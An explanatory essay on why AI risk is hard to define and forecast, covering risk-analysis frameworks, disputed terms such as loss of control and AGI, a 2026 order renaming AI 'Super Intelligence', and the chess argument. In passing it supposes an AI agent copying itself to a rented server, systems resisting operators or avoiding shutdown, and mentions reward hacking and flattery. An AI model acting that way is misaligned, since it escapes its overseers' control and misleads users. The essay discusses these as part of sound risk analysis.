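# Why AI risk is hard to discuss, and whether that makes it less important

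## What does it take to specify a risk, and what is missing for AI?

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from developing or using artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which are computer systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Some of these harms have already happened, such as racial disparities in the software that some American courts use to score defendants. Others may never happen, including the gravest, existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who worry about the graver harms often cannot say in detail how they would come about, and their probability estimates can differ a hundredfold. Critics sometimes conclude that there is little to worry about, or at least nothing definite enough to act on. Judging whether they are right requires knowing what a well-described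 risk looks like.

Defining risk is an old problem. When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define "risk". Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the committee gave up after four years and advised each author to pick a definition and explain it clearly. Writers on AI have not always followed this advice. Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, reviewed about three dozen sets of principles for governing AI and found that nearly a third make risk a central idea, but that none of them adequately explains how to define and measure risk when the future is uncertain. The literature review *AI Risk* has a rule for excluding texts that list, say, ten prominent risks of AI without discussing what a risk is.

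### Three questions, and a dam

The most useful definition of risk comes from a debate about nuclear reactors. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) treats a risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each scenario sᵢ gets a probability pᵢ and a measure of damage xᵢ, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. Risk analysts still work this way, and Paté-Cornell (2025) cites the 1981 paper to define risk.

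Take an earth dam above a small town. The figures in this table are invented and only their form matters.

| What can happen | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance per year of at least that many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seepage erodes the dam from within; the town has hours to leave | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.00125 |
| An extreme flood pours over the crest by day | 1 in 5,000 | 60 | 0.00025 |
| An earthquake breaches the dam at night | 1 in 20,000 | 900 | 0.00005 |

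The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom row up. Plotting these totals against the number of deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve, and they insist that the risk is the curve itself, not its average. The average here is 0.062 deaths a year, about the same as for a road junction where one person dies every sixteen years, but nobody would plan for the two in the same way.

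No engineer knows that the figure in the earthquake row is 1 in 20,000. In a second version of the definition, the two analysts imagine running the installation for a vast number of years, call the resulting rate of each scenario its frequency, and assign probabilities to the possible values of that frequency. An engineer can then be 90 per cent confident that the true rate is below a given value. The engineer bases these probabilities on general knowledge of the design, the record of this particular dam, and the record of similar dams, and combines this evidence using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

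The table also lacks a row for accidents nobody has thought of. Critics of an early study of reactor safety objected that the list of possible accidents is endless, so any finite analysis leaves some out. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category called "other" and asking what probability it deserves. Analysts always have at least one piece of evidence about this, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet, or they would have listed it. This makes the objection easier to handle but doesn't fully answer it. Looking back at the field later, Garrick still considered incompleteness the criticism that stands out above all others, and he had in mind nuclear plants, which many people regard as the most mature case.

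### The same questions about AI

Kaplan advises anyone starting a risk assessment to first write a very clear description of the scenario in which everything goes as planned. This is easy for the dam, which should hold back the water while the spillway carries off the floods. It is also easy for some AI systems. A program that screens photographs for skin cancer should flag malignant lesions and pass benign ones, and an assessor can then use test results and patient numbers to fill in all three columns.

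Specifying a risk is much harder for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, which other people adapt to uses such as coding, medicine and finance. Its designers may not foresee these uses, so there is no single plan for events to depart from, and the first column tends to list families of harm when it should list scenarios. In misuse, a person uses an AI system for a malicious end, such as writing malware. In an accident, the system behaves in a way that nobody intended. In a loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter. Structural change causes harm through incentives, even when everyone is competent and means well. For example, better data processing might let states locate each other's nuclear launchers, which would weaken deterrence and make war more likely.

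These families are a reasonable way to organize AI risks, but they work poorly as a list of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick require mutually exclusive categories, so that no event is counted twice and the probabilities can be added. The families overlap. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author point out in a forum post on structural risk that a developer may skimp on safety because of competitive incentives, and the resulting accident then has a structural cause. There are many more detailed lists. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks from 74 earlier taxonomies. But an entry on a list is not yet a scenario, which needs a beginning, a middle and a measurable end.

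The second column is harder to fill in. For the dam, the engineer can use the record of similar dams. For an AI catastrophe that has never occurred, the only record is the time that has passed without one, and we can estimate roughly how much evidence that provides. If an event strikes at a steady rate of φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). At a rate of 1 in 100 a year, the chance of a thousand dam-years without some type of failure is about 0.00005, so the engineer can rule that rate out. OpenAI brought these models to the general public when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years without catastrophe have a chance of 96 per cent if the true rate is 1 in 100 a year, and still 67 per cent if it is 1 in 10, so such a record barely helps us tell the two rates apart. The assumption of a steady rate is also false, since AI systems change a good deal from year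 to year.

The third column, damage, could stay blank even if we knew exactly what was going to happen, because people can disagree about how bad an outcome is. *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein's list of his own worries, includes a gradual loss of control. In this scenario, people hand over more and more decisions to AI, in companies, agencies and courts, until AI runs society and people are passengers in it. Sohl-Dickstein would find this unfortunate because he values human agency, but he also thinks it could in many ways be good for humanity. He expects people with different values to disagree about how severe it would be.

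### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish hazard from risk. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They define risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and the resulting damage, and hazard as the same set without the probabilities. Much discussion of AI risk is about hazards in this sense, because it gives a scenario and the damage but no probability.

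Researchers who study natural disasters instead divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption (and many of these researchers, unlike the two engineers, include its probability in the definition of hazard). Exposure is the people and buildings within reach. Vulnerability is how badly an eruption would hurt them, which depends on shelters, supplies and evacuation plans. If any of the three is absent, there is no risk. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies this scheme to AI and shows that different systems are worrying for different reasons. With the skin-cancer program, the concern is the hazard, since a missed tumour can kill. With a program that recommends videos, it is exposure, since the program does little harm to any one viewer but reaches practically everyone who uses the platform. With a social robot in a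 care home, it is vulnerability, since exposure is small and the errors are mostly breaches of manners, but the users are old and easily misled.

The distinction has some practical effect in law. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which Zanotti and colleagues consider too simple for assessing AI. This definition starts with the second of the three questions and assumes the first has been answered. Deepfakes, which are fabricated but convincing images or recordings, fall into one of the Act's more lightly regulated tiers, but Schiaffonati argued in a May 2026 talk that they can be very risky when exposure is high.

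Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, are what the three philosophers call multi-hazard systems. The same model may misdiagnose a patient, misjudge the stock market and help a stranger write malware, and nobody can list all the hazards in advance. People cannot reduce a hazard they cannot name, but they can still keep such models out of settings where errors kill, release them to a few users first, and look after those least able to protect themselves. The most practical consequence of the scheme, it seems to me, is that people can act on the other two components of risk even when they know only some of the hazards. The philosophers concede, however, that some harms may appear only once a whole society uses a system, and a small trial would miss those.

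### Risk, uncertainty and two further conditions

The economist Frank Knight made the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1921. He used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured, such as the odds at roulette, and reserved "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind because he thought the two were so different. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, revived the distinction in *Keep it complex* (2010) to criticize expert advisers, who in his experience reduce every unknown to a probability.

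Stirling's own scheme, in the 2012 version given in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, has two axes. One is how firmly people think they know the probabilities, and the other is how firmly they think they know the possible outcomes. When both are firm, the condition is risk. The skin-cancer program fits here, as long as its patients resemble those in the tests. When people can describe the outcome but have no firm basis for a probability, the condition is uncertainty. An attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to design is an example. The third condition, ambiguity, is a dispute about which outcomes count and what they count as. This dispute can continue after the event, since people who have every record of a court's scoring software may still disagree over whether it treated defendants unfairly. In the last condition, ignorance, people have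 firm knowledge of neither the probabilities nor the outcomes, and they do not know what they do not know. An ability that nobody foresaw, and that appears only when a model is in use, is a fair example.

Different versions of loss of control fall under different conditions in Stirling's scheme. A sudden version, in which an AI system resists its operators and people agree that this is a disaster, looks like uncertainty. The slow handover that worries Sohl-Dickstein is closer to ambiguity, and the paths that nobody has imagined are ignorance. Stirling warns that the four conditions describe how people regard their knowledge and do not rank it objectively. Two experts can put the same AI harm under different conditions, and often this is all they disagree about.

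Kaplan and Garrick do not accept the line between risk and uncertainty. They treat a probability as a state of knowledge, so they think one is needed precisely when data are scarce, and that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same figure. Stirling grants that anyone can assign a subjective probability under uncertainty, but he denies that doing so will yield one objectively correct answer. He has a good example in 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Their results differ by many orders of magnitude, so a minister could justify almost any ranking of the technologies by choosing which studies to cite. Many of the studies give tiny error ranges or none. This does not strictly refute Kaplan and Garrick, since the teams behind the studies may have started from different evidence and assumptions. In practice, analysts usually do, and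 those assessing AI risk certainly do.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and contested concepts

Writers use "ambiguity" in different senses. Stirling means a dispute over outcomes, while Smith and Stern (2011), writing about climate policy, use it for Knight's uncertainty. In its ordinary linguistic sense, it means that one word has several distinct meanings, which is one of three different ways a concept can be nebulous.

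"Structural risk" has two meanings. Some people use it for a category of harms, and others for a way of looking at any harm by considering the incentives behind it. The difference matters when somebody asks what share of AI risk is structural, because the question makes no sense under the second meaning, as Whittlestone and a co-author observe. The solution is to give each meaning its own term, as Kaplan and Garrick did when they found two schools disagreeing over "probability" and named one of the two ideas "frequency".

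A term is vague when it has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Suppose everyone accepts the definition of loss of control given above. A company has not lost control if its managers can override its AI systems within minutes, and it more or less has if they could do so only by closing the business permanently. The definition does not settle some cases in between. Splitting the word into several meanings would not help with these, but drawing a line would, even a slightly arbitrary one like the legal age of majority.

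Neither cure works on fairness. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called ideas such as art and democracy "essentially contested concepts", because people argue endlessly over their proper use when each side has a standard of value at stake. Programmers need a formula for fairness before they can build it into a hiring or sentencing system, since, as Budish notes, code handles ambiguity badly. They can choose one, but people who hold another view of justice will reject it, even though they understand what the word "fairness" means.

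How hard an AI risk is to describe varies from harm to harm, from the skin-cancer program, where it is easy, to loss of control, where it is very hard. Whether that difficulty affects how much the risk matters is a separate question. Kaplan and Garrick's critic confused the two, arguing that society should not build reactors because the list of possible accidents is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is incomplete but rejected the conclusion, because any alternative to building reactors has an incomplete list too. The same reasoning applies to AI, where blank rows in the table are not by themselves a reason to halt development or to continue it.

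## Why do the central words mean different things to different people?

"Risk" is only one of the difficult words in this debate. Most of the terms used with it have several published definitions, because people wrote them for different purposes. Legislators, forecasters and philosophers use the same word in the same argument, but a legislator needs a definition that a court can apply, a forecaster needs an event that will clearly have happened or not by some date, and a philosopher wants to pick out whatever would matter most.

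The term "AI risk" has more than one definition. The European Union's AI Act counts only harm as risk. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, published a framework for managing AI risk in which risks can have good or bad consequences. If a hiring program might find better candidates than a company expected, that possibility is a risk under NIST's definition but not the EU's.

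A bigger difference is the scale of harm people have in mind. Neither of these definitions sets a minimum, but in arguments about the future of AI, "AI risk" often means only the worst outcomes. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) borrow the phrase "AI risk skepticism" for doubts about existential risk in particular. In that usage, Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on the harms of existing AI systems, is a sceptic about AI risk, even though she takes it very seriously by the EU's definition. Likewise, the racial disparities in court software are an AI risk to a European regulator, but not to somebody who uses the phrase to mean extinction.

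### Existential and catastrophic

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 as a threat either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), writes of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia. Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving the term mainly for human extinction.

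Two cases show that the narrow definition is not simply a stricter version of the older one. If a government used AI surveillance to make its rule permanent, and billions of people lived under it forever, this would be an existential catastrophe for Ord but not under the narrow definition. If AI systems killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilization of their own, the narrow definition would apply because humanity would be extinct. On Bostrom's wording, however, this is arguably not an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth would be doing well.

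Swoboda and colleagues made their proposal after finding that people on both sides of the debate blur "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential". Among the critics, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence in her book *Unmasking AI* without distinguishing between them. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, groups "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" together and contrasts them with immediate, tangible risks. On the other side, an article by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the techniques behind current AI, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. An overview by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors uses both "catastrophic" and "existential" without explaining how they differ.

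The philosophers' last example is Joseph Carlsmith's paper on AI systems that seek power, which they say doesn't define existential risk. This seems to be a mistake, because the version Carlsmith released in 2022 defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity, which is broader than extinction. In any case, five hand-picked examples can show that the blurring happens on both sides, but not how common it is.

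The reason given for the narrow definition is that people who discuss AI mostly have extinction in mind. It would also make probability estimates easier to compare. Someone might think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI kills everyone and a further 10 per cent chance that people survive under a regime they can never remove (both figures are invented). Their probability of an existential catastrophe would be 5 per cent under the narrow definition and 15 per cent under the broad one, even though their beliefs about the future are the same.

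If "existential risk" meant only extinction, there would be no term for the other ways humanity could lose its future. These include collapse, dystopia, and the gradual handover of decisions to AI that worries Sohl-Dickstein, if it goes badly and nobody can reverse it. Writers who mean extinction can already say "extinction risk", so there is a good case for keeping "existential" broad and saying "extinction" more often.

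"Catastrophic" varies much more, because its definitions usually set a numerical threshold. A 2025 California law on the most advanced AI models defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, the editors of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), thought that 10 million deaths would clearly count as a global catastrophe and 10,000 would not. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Covid-19 meets Bostrom and Ćirković's standard but falls far short of the tournament's. An AI-assisted cyberattack that killed 200 hospital patients could qualify only under the California law.

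### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. California's law requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury.

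Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, copies itself to a rented server, and engineers find and delete the copy two days later. The episode fits the European wording, because people could not reliably shut the model down during those two days. It does not fit the report's wording, because there was a way to regain control, and it would not trigger California's injury clause, because nobody was hurt.

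The gradual handover, by contrast, fits the European wording badly, because an engineer could still switch off any particular model. But it does fit the report's category of passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight because the systems are too opaque or because competition pushes them to delegate. A statement such as "we have already had a loss of control" may therefore be true, false or undecided, depending on which document's definition the speaker is using.

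### AGI, and what its definition does to a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Swoboda and colleagues describe it as systems that perform well across a wide range of tasks, similar to humans. OpenAI's 2018 charter is stricter, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A chatbot that writes competent essays, code and legal letters, but needs a person to check the results, arguably fits Swoboda and colleagues' description but not OpenAI's.

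OpenAI has also used a financial definition of AGI. In December 2024 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported on an agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft under which AGI would be achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could pass that test with one narrow but very profitable product, or fail it with a brilliant system that competitors copied. The definition makes some sense in a contract, because accountants can check profits.

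These differences matter when people forecast the date of AGI. Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, has two long-running questions about this. In the easier one, a "weakly general" system must pass a modest Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. In the other, the "first general AI system" must pass a long, adversarial Turing test, answer exam questions from dozens of subjects, solve programming problems and direct a robot to assemble a model car.

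*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets a different bar, requiring AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute put the question to a panel of experts and to superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate predictions.

| Who answered, in 2026 | What has to exist | Median date |
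|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July | A "weakly general" AI system | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July | The "first general AI system", which includes the model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, April–May | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, April–May | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

A journalist could report any of the four dates as the forecast for AGI. The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the definition, because both forecasts come from the same website on the same date, and probably from many of the same people (about 1,800 answered one question and 1,900 the other). Changing the definition moves the median by just over four years. The last two rows use the same definition but different respondents, and their dates differ by three years.

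The gap of 15 to 18 years between the second row and the last two is harder to explain, because the rows differ in several ways at once. People who choose to forecast AI on a website in their spare time may expect faster progress than an invited panel does. The institute's definition requires excellence in every desk job, but it doesn't require a robot that can build a model car, so it is not stricter in every respect. The experts' date is also conditional ("if before 2100"), and their median probability that AGI arrives by then is 80 per cent. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80) and would reach even odds only some years later, so the gap between the panel and the website would be wider without the condition. Separating the effect of the definition from that of the respondents would require putting both questions to both groups.

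For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and randomly assigned them different wordings of the question. Some estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation could be fully automated, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

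Random assignment rules out a difference in who answered as the cause of the 69-year gap. But the definitions probably don't explain all of it either, because the two events are nearly the same. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and if machines do every task better, it is not obvious what would delay the automation of occupations for another lifetime. The researchers seem to have reacted to what each wording brought to mind as well as to its literal meaning. So a precise definition helps people compare forecasts, but does not guarantee that the forecasters have thought through what it implies.

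### Superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the word "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains of interest. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* includes a stronger definition from *USA Today*, in which people in the AI industry use the word for a system that is smarter and more capable than humans at every imaginable skill. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* gives a weaker definition, which requires AI to substantially outperform people across a broad range of activities.

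The three definitions differ in how many abilities count. A system might do better science, mathematics and programming than anyone alive but be a mediocre negotiator and a bad comedian. It would be superintelligent in the mild sense but not in the industry's sense, and Bostrom's readers could disagree about whether it meets his definition. All three would exclude the program that screens photographs for skin cancer. Since 29 September 2026, however, the US executive branch has had to call that program "Super Intelligence".

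### The order of 29 September 2026

On 19 September, President Donald Trump asked his social media followers to choose a new name for artificial intelligence from "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. Three days later, he told the United Nations General Assembly that the name should instead be "super intelligence". He said the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, promptly raised the problem that the new name was already a term of art.

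Trump signed the order a week after the speech, hours after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders about the risks of AI. The official text is the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Hindustan Times printed in full. The order opens by saying that today's systems far exceed what people had in mind when they coined "artificial intelligence", and that the government's vocabulary should reflect this. Agencies must therefore write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations, contracts, grants or other historical documents.

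The order changed the word, but for now "Super Intelligence" means exactly what "artificial intelligence" means in a federal statute from the start of 2021. The statute covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. These include the skin-cancer program and presumably most spam filters.

The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to send him draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence" in a way that reflects the capabilities praised in the opening section. The adviser had to include an assessment of whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory one, any amendments needed in other laws, and recommendations for further action by the president or the executive branch.

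Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, plays down the immediate effect of Executive Order 14434, which changes no statute, imposes no duties on private parties and contains no penalties. The lawyers thought the definition could matter later, because Congress could broaden or narrow the current meaning of "artificial intelligence", and laws that rely on it would then cover more or fewer products. A definition based on the achievements of the most advanced systems might exclude the skin-cancer program and so end any duties that now apply to it as AI.

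Agencies adopted the vocabulary quickly. By the day after the order, NIST had renamed a page it created in June 2017 to *Super intelligence* (2017). The page described the agency's "super intelligence efforts" in testing, guidelines and standards. An official who knows the order would take the phrase to mean routine work on software, but a reader of Bostrom might think the government is testing something cleverer than all of humanity. The Food and Drug Administration switched to the new term on 16 November, IBTimes UK reported, and made clear that companies sending it information had no new obligations.

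The 60 days ran out on 28 November. By the beginning of December, there was no public sign that the science adviser had delivered a definition. He may have delivered one privately, because the order requires only that the proposal reach the president and, as Arnold & Porter noted, leaves open whether anyone else will see it. In a public post on 28 November, Trump criticized a Fox News presenter for saying "AI" and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would soon make his term mandatory.

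The SEC had announced no formal change by the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the agency could issue guidance or question companies about their filings, but a binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis and could face a free-speech challenge.

Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and the president's party will not control the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections and want to use them to investigate the administration's dealings with technology companies. The interim definition may therefore last a long time. While it does, one category of software will have two official names, "artificial intelligence" in the statutes and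 "Super Intelligence" in nearly everything that agencies write about them.

### Who gains from a loose term?

Hindustan Times describes the administration's renaming as an attempt to improve AI's public image. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

AI companies may gain too. In an interview quoted by The Week, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos said developers have every interest in calling their products "super", though he considered it just marketing. On earnings calls about a month after the order, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX said "super intelligence". The heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet have just as much to sell but kept saying "AI", so the commercial advantage evidently isn't obvious to everyone in the business.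 Tom's Guide suggests that users might check a chatbot's answers less carefully if they believed it was superintelligent, which is plausible, but the article offers no evidence for it.

People who fear superintelligence, like the companies they disagree with, have a stake in how the word is used. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*, an opinion piece, argues that the new name normalizes the danger. If superintelligence is something the government already has and tests, the public stops asking whether anyone should build it and asks only who will win the race. The name could also alarm people, because "superintelligence" suggests human extinction to anyone who has read the warnings. That is an odd association for a government to seek if it wants to reassure voters. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

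Both sides in the older argument about existential risk can also benefit from loose language. An advocate can get a listener who is thinking of a cyberattack to agree that AI might cause a catastrophe, then continue as if the listener had agreed that it might cause extinction. A critic can make extinction sound far-fetched and leave the impression that a catastrophe that kills a thousand people is equally far-fetched. Neither needs to be dishonest, since a speaker who uses "catastrophe" and "extinction" as synonyms won't notice the switch.

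Leaving some terms loose can still be useful. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Technology executives, academics, politicians and philanthropists signed it. They would probably not have agreed on how the extinction would happen. By leaving that out, the statement could show that concern was widespread, which many people did not know at the time.

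Researchers often need loose words at the start. Biologists used the word "gene" for more than forty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and a strict definition in 1910 would probably have been wrong. "Artificial intelligence" is also a loose term. John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in an August 1955 proposal for a summer research project, and it has since covered logic programs, chess computers and chatbots, which have little in common technically. A tight definition from 1955 would have excluded most of what the field later achieved. A broad term is also useful in law, because legislators do not have to amend a statute each time engineers invent a new method.

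How precise a term needs to be depends on how people plan to use it. Nobody had to pay a fine or shut down a laboratory because of the sentence from 2023, so it mattered little exactly what its terms meant. Definitions matter more in a forecast, where two definitions produce two dates, and in a contract or law, where they can determine what people owe each other.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it. The institute meant systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. That definition is clear enough for people deciding whether to sign, but an inspector enforcing the ban would need to know which tasks "essentially all" leaves out, and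 how to test a system that nobody has finished building. The American executive branch currently uses "super intelligence" in a sense that includes the skin-cancer program, so under its usage the ban would cover that program too.

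## Why can nobody say exactly how the harm would happen?

Two people can agree on what "loss of control" means and still get stuck when one of them asks how it would happen. The answer is usually either vague, such as that the systems would outwit everyone, or so specific that it sounds like a film plot. A precise answer is hard to give partly because the systems don't exist yet, there are few precedents, and people will react to whatever happens. Another argument is that nobody could describe a more capable opponent's moves in advance, even if its victory were certain.

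### Systems nobody has built

An engineer who worries about a dam can look at the drawings. The AI systems that cause the most worry do not exist yet, and even their future developers may have no equivalent to look at, because developers train models instead of assembling them part by part. CeSIA's *AI Safety is Challenging*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, explains that developers know how to run the training but not which procedures the model has learned. In one of its examples, a very rare word made a GPT model behave erratically. The word was in the list that the software used to cut text into pieces, but not in the text that the model learned from. An analyst could have predicted that the model would have some strange faults, but could hardly have predicted this one.

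How much this matters depends on how closely future systems resemble present ones. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. Their examples are flattering users and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. The faults of today's chatbots are a decent guide to future risks if this argument is right, but a poor one if training eventually produces abilities of a new kind.

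History is little help in predicting the worst outcomes. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the base rate of human extinction is zero and that forecasts quickly become less accurate over longer periods. The zero is not very reassuring, since nobody would be alive to record a different figure. Parts of a catastrophe do have precedents, however. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites small trading errors that set off chains of automated responses in financial markets, and single power stations whose failure spread through a grid. These show how a disturbance can grow, but in both cases people were able to repair the damage.

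### People react to forecasts

A forecast about AI can change what people do about AI, unlike an engineer's report about water, which has no effect on how the water behaves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI might skip its own safety tests to keep up, and so cause the accident that the forecasters feared.

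A forecast can also become wrong because people act on it. If a warning about AI leads to a law that prevents the harm, the warning will look like a false alarm afterwards. To say exactly how the harm would happen, you therefore have to predict the technology, how companies, voters and governments will respond to it, and how they will respond to the prediction. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before anyone builds it.

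### The chess argument

The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has argued for two decades that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous, turned this difficulty into an argument, which Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov.

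Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves. But they knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to beat nearly anyone.

This seems paradoxical, because a game's result depends entirely on its moves. Arbital resolves the paradox with a second, imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and its opponent, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The opponent then has the same expectations about each program's next move, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is possible because the opponent can't work out where all the possible sequences of moves lead. For the same reason, a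 move that looks bad to the opponent probably has a hidden advantage if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. A friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he expects to arrive there. If superhuman AI is like this, asking exactly how it would defeat us won't tell us whether it could, because we would be unable to answer either way.

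But the argument only works if we know the player's goal. Yudkowsky says he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do, and Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal. People disagree about whether a future AI system's goals would conflict with ours, and the chess argument can't settle this. Arbital's partial answer is that we can sometimes recognize the means without knowing the end. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it was built to carry electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for. Similarly, a system with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. That makes a conflict more plausible, but it doesn't show whether training will produce systems with ambitious goals.

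Chess also has fixed rules, a visible board and no luck. Outside chess, there are limits to what intelligence can do. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks, where each collision multiplies the uncertainty about its position by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows as large as a disk, so not even a superintelligence could predict the ball's path any further. But a real pinball machine has flippers, and a good player keeps the ball in play without predicting 12 bounces. A capable AI system could do something similar if it could quickly see the results of its actions and act again.

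In war and politics, people often can't tell whether they are winning. *Playing in the dark*, another forum post, discusses the "Whiz Kids", the young quantitative analysts whom the defence secretary Robert McNamara brought into the American government. It describes their deliberations over Vietnam as careful, but they had no reliable measure of progress, and the outcome was a catastrophe. This is good evidence that brilliance does not guarantee victory, but weaker evidence about an opponent far more capable than any human, because the Whiz Kids were at most slightly cleverer than the people they were trying to beat.

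The most important difference between chess and a conflict with AI may be that chess players start with equal pieces. A grandmaster with only a king and two pawns would lose to a competent amateur with a full set. An AI system that controls no money, factories or weapons starts in a similar position, and its chances depend on how much people hand over to it. So the chess argument is a good reason not to expect someone who fears a hostile and vastly more capable AI to describe in detail how it would win, but it is not evidence that such an AI will exist or that people will give it those resources.

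### What detail does to a probability

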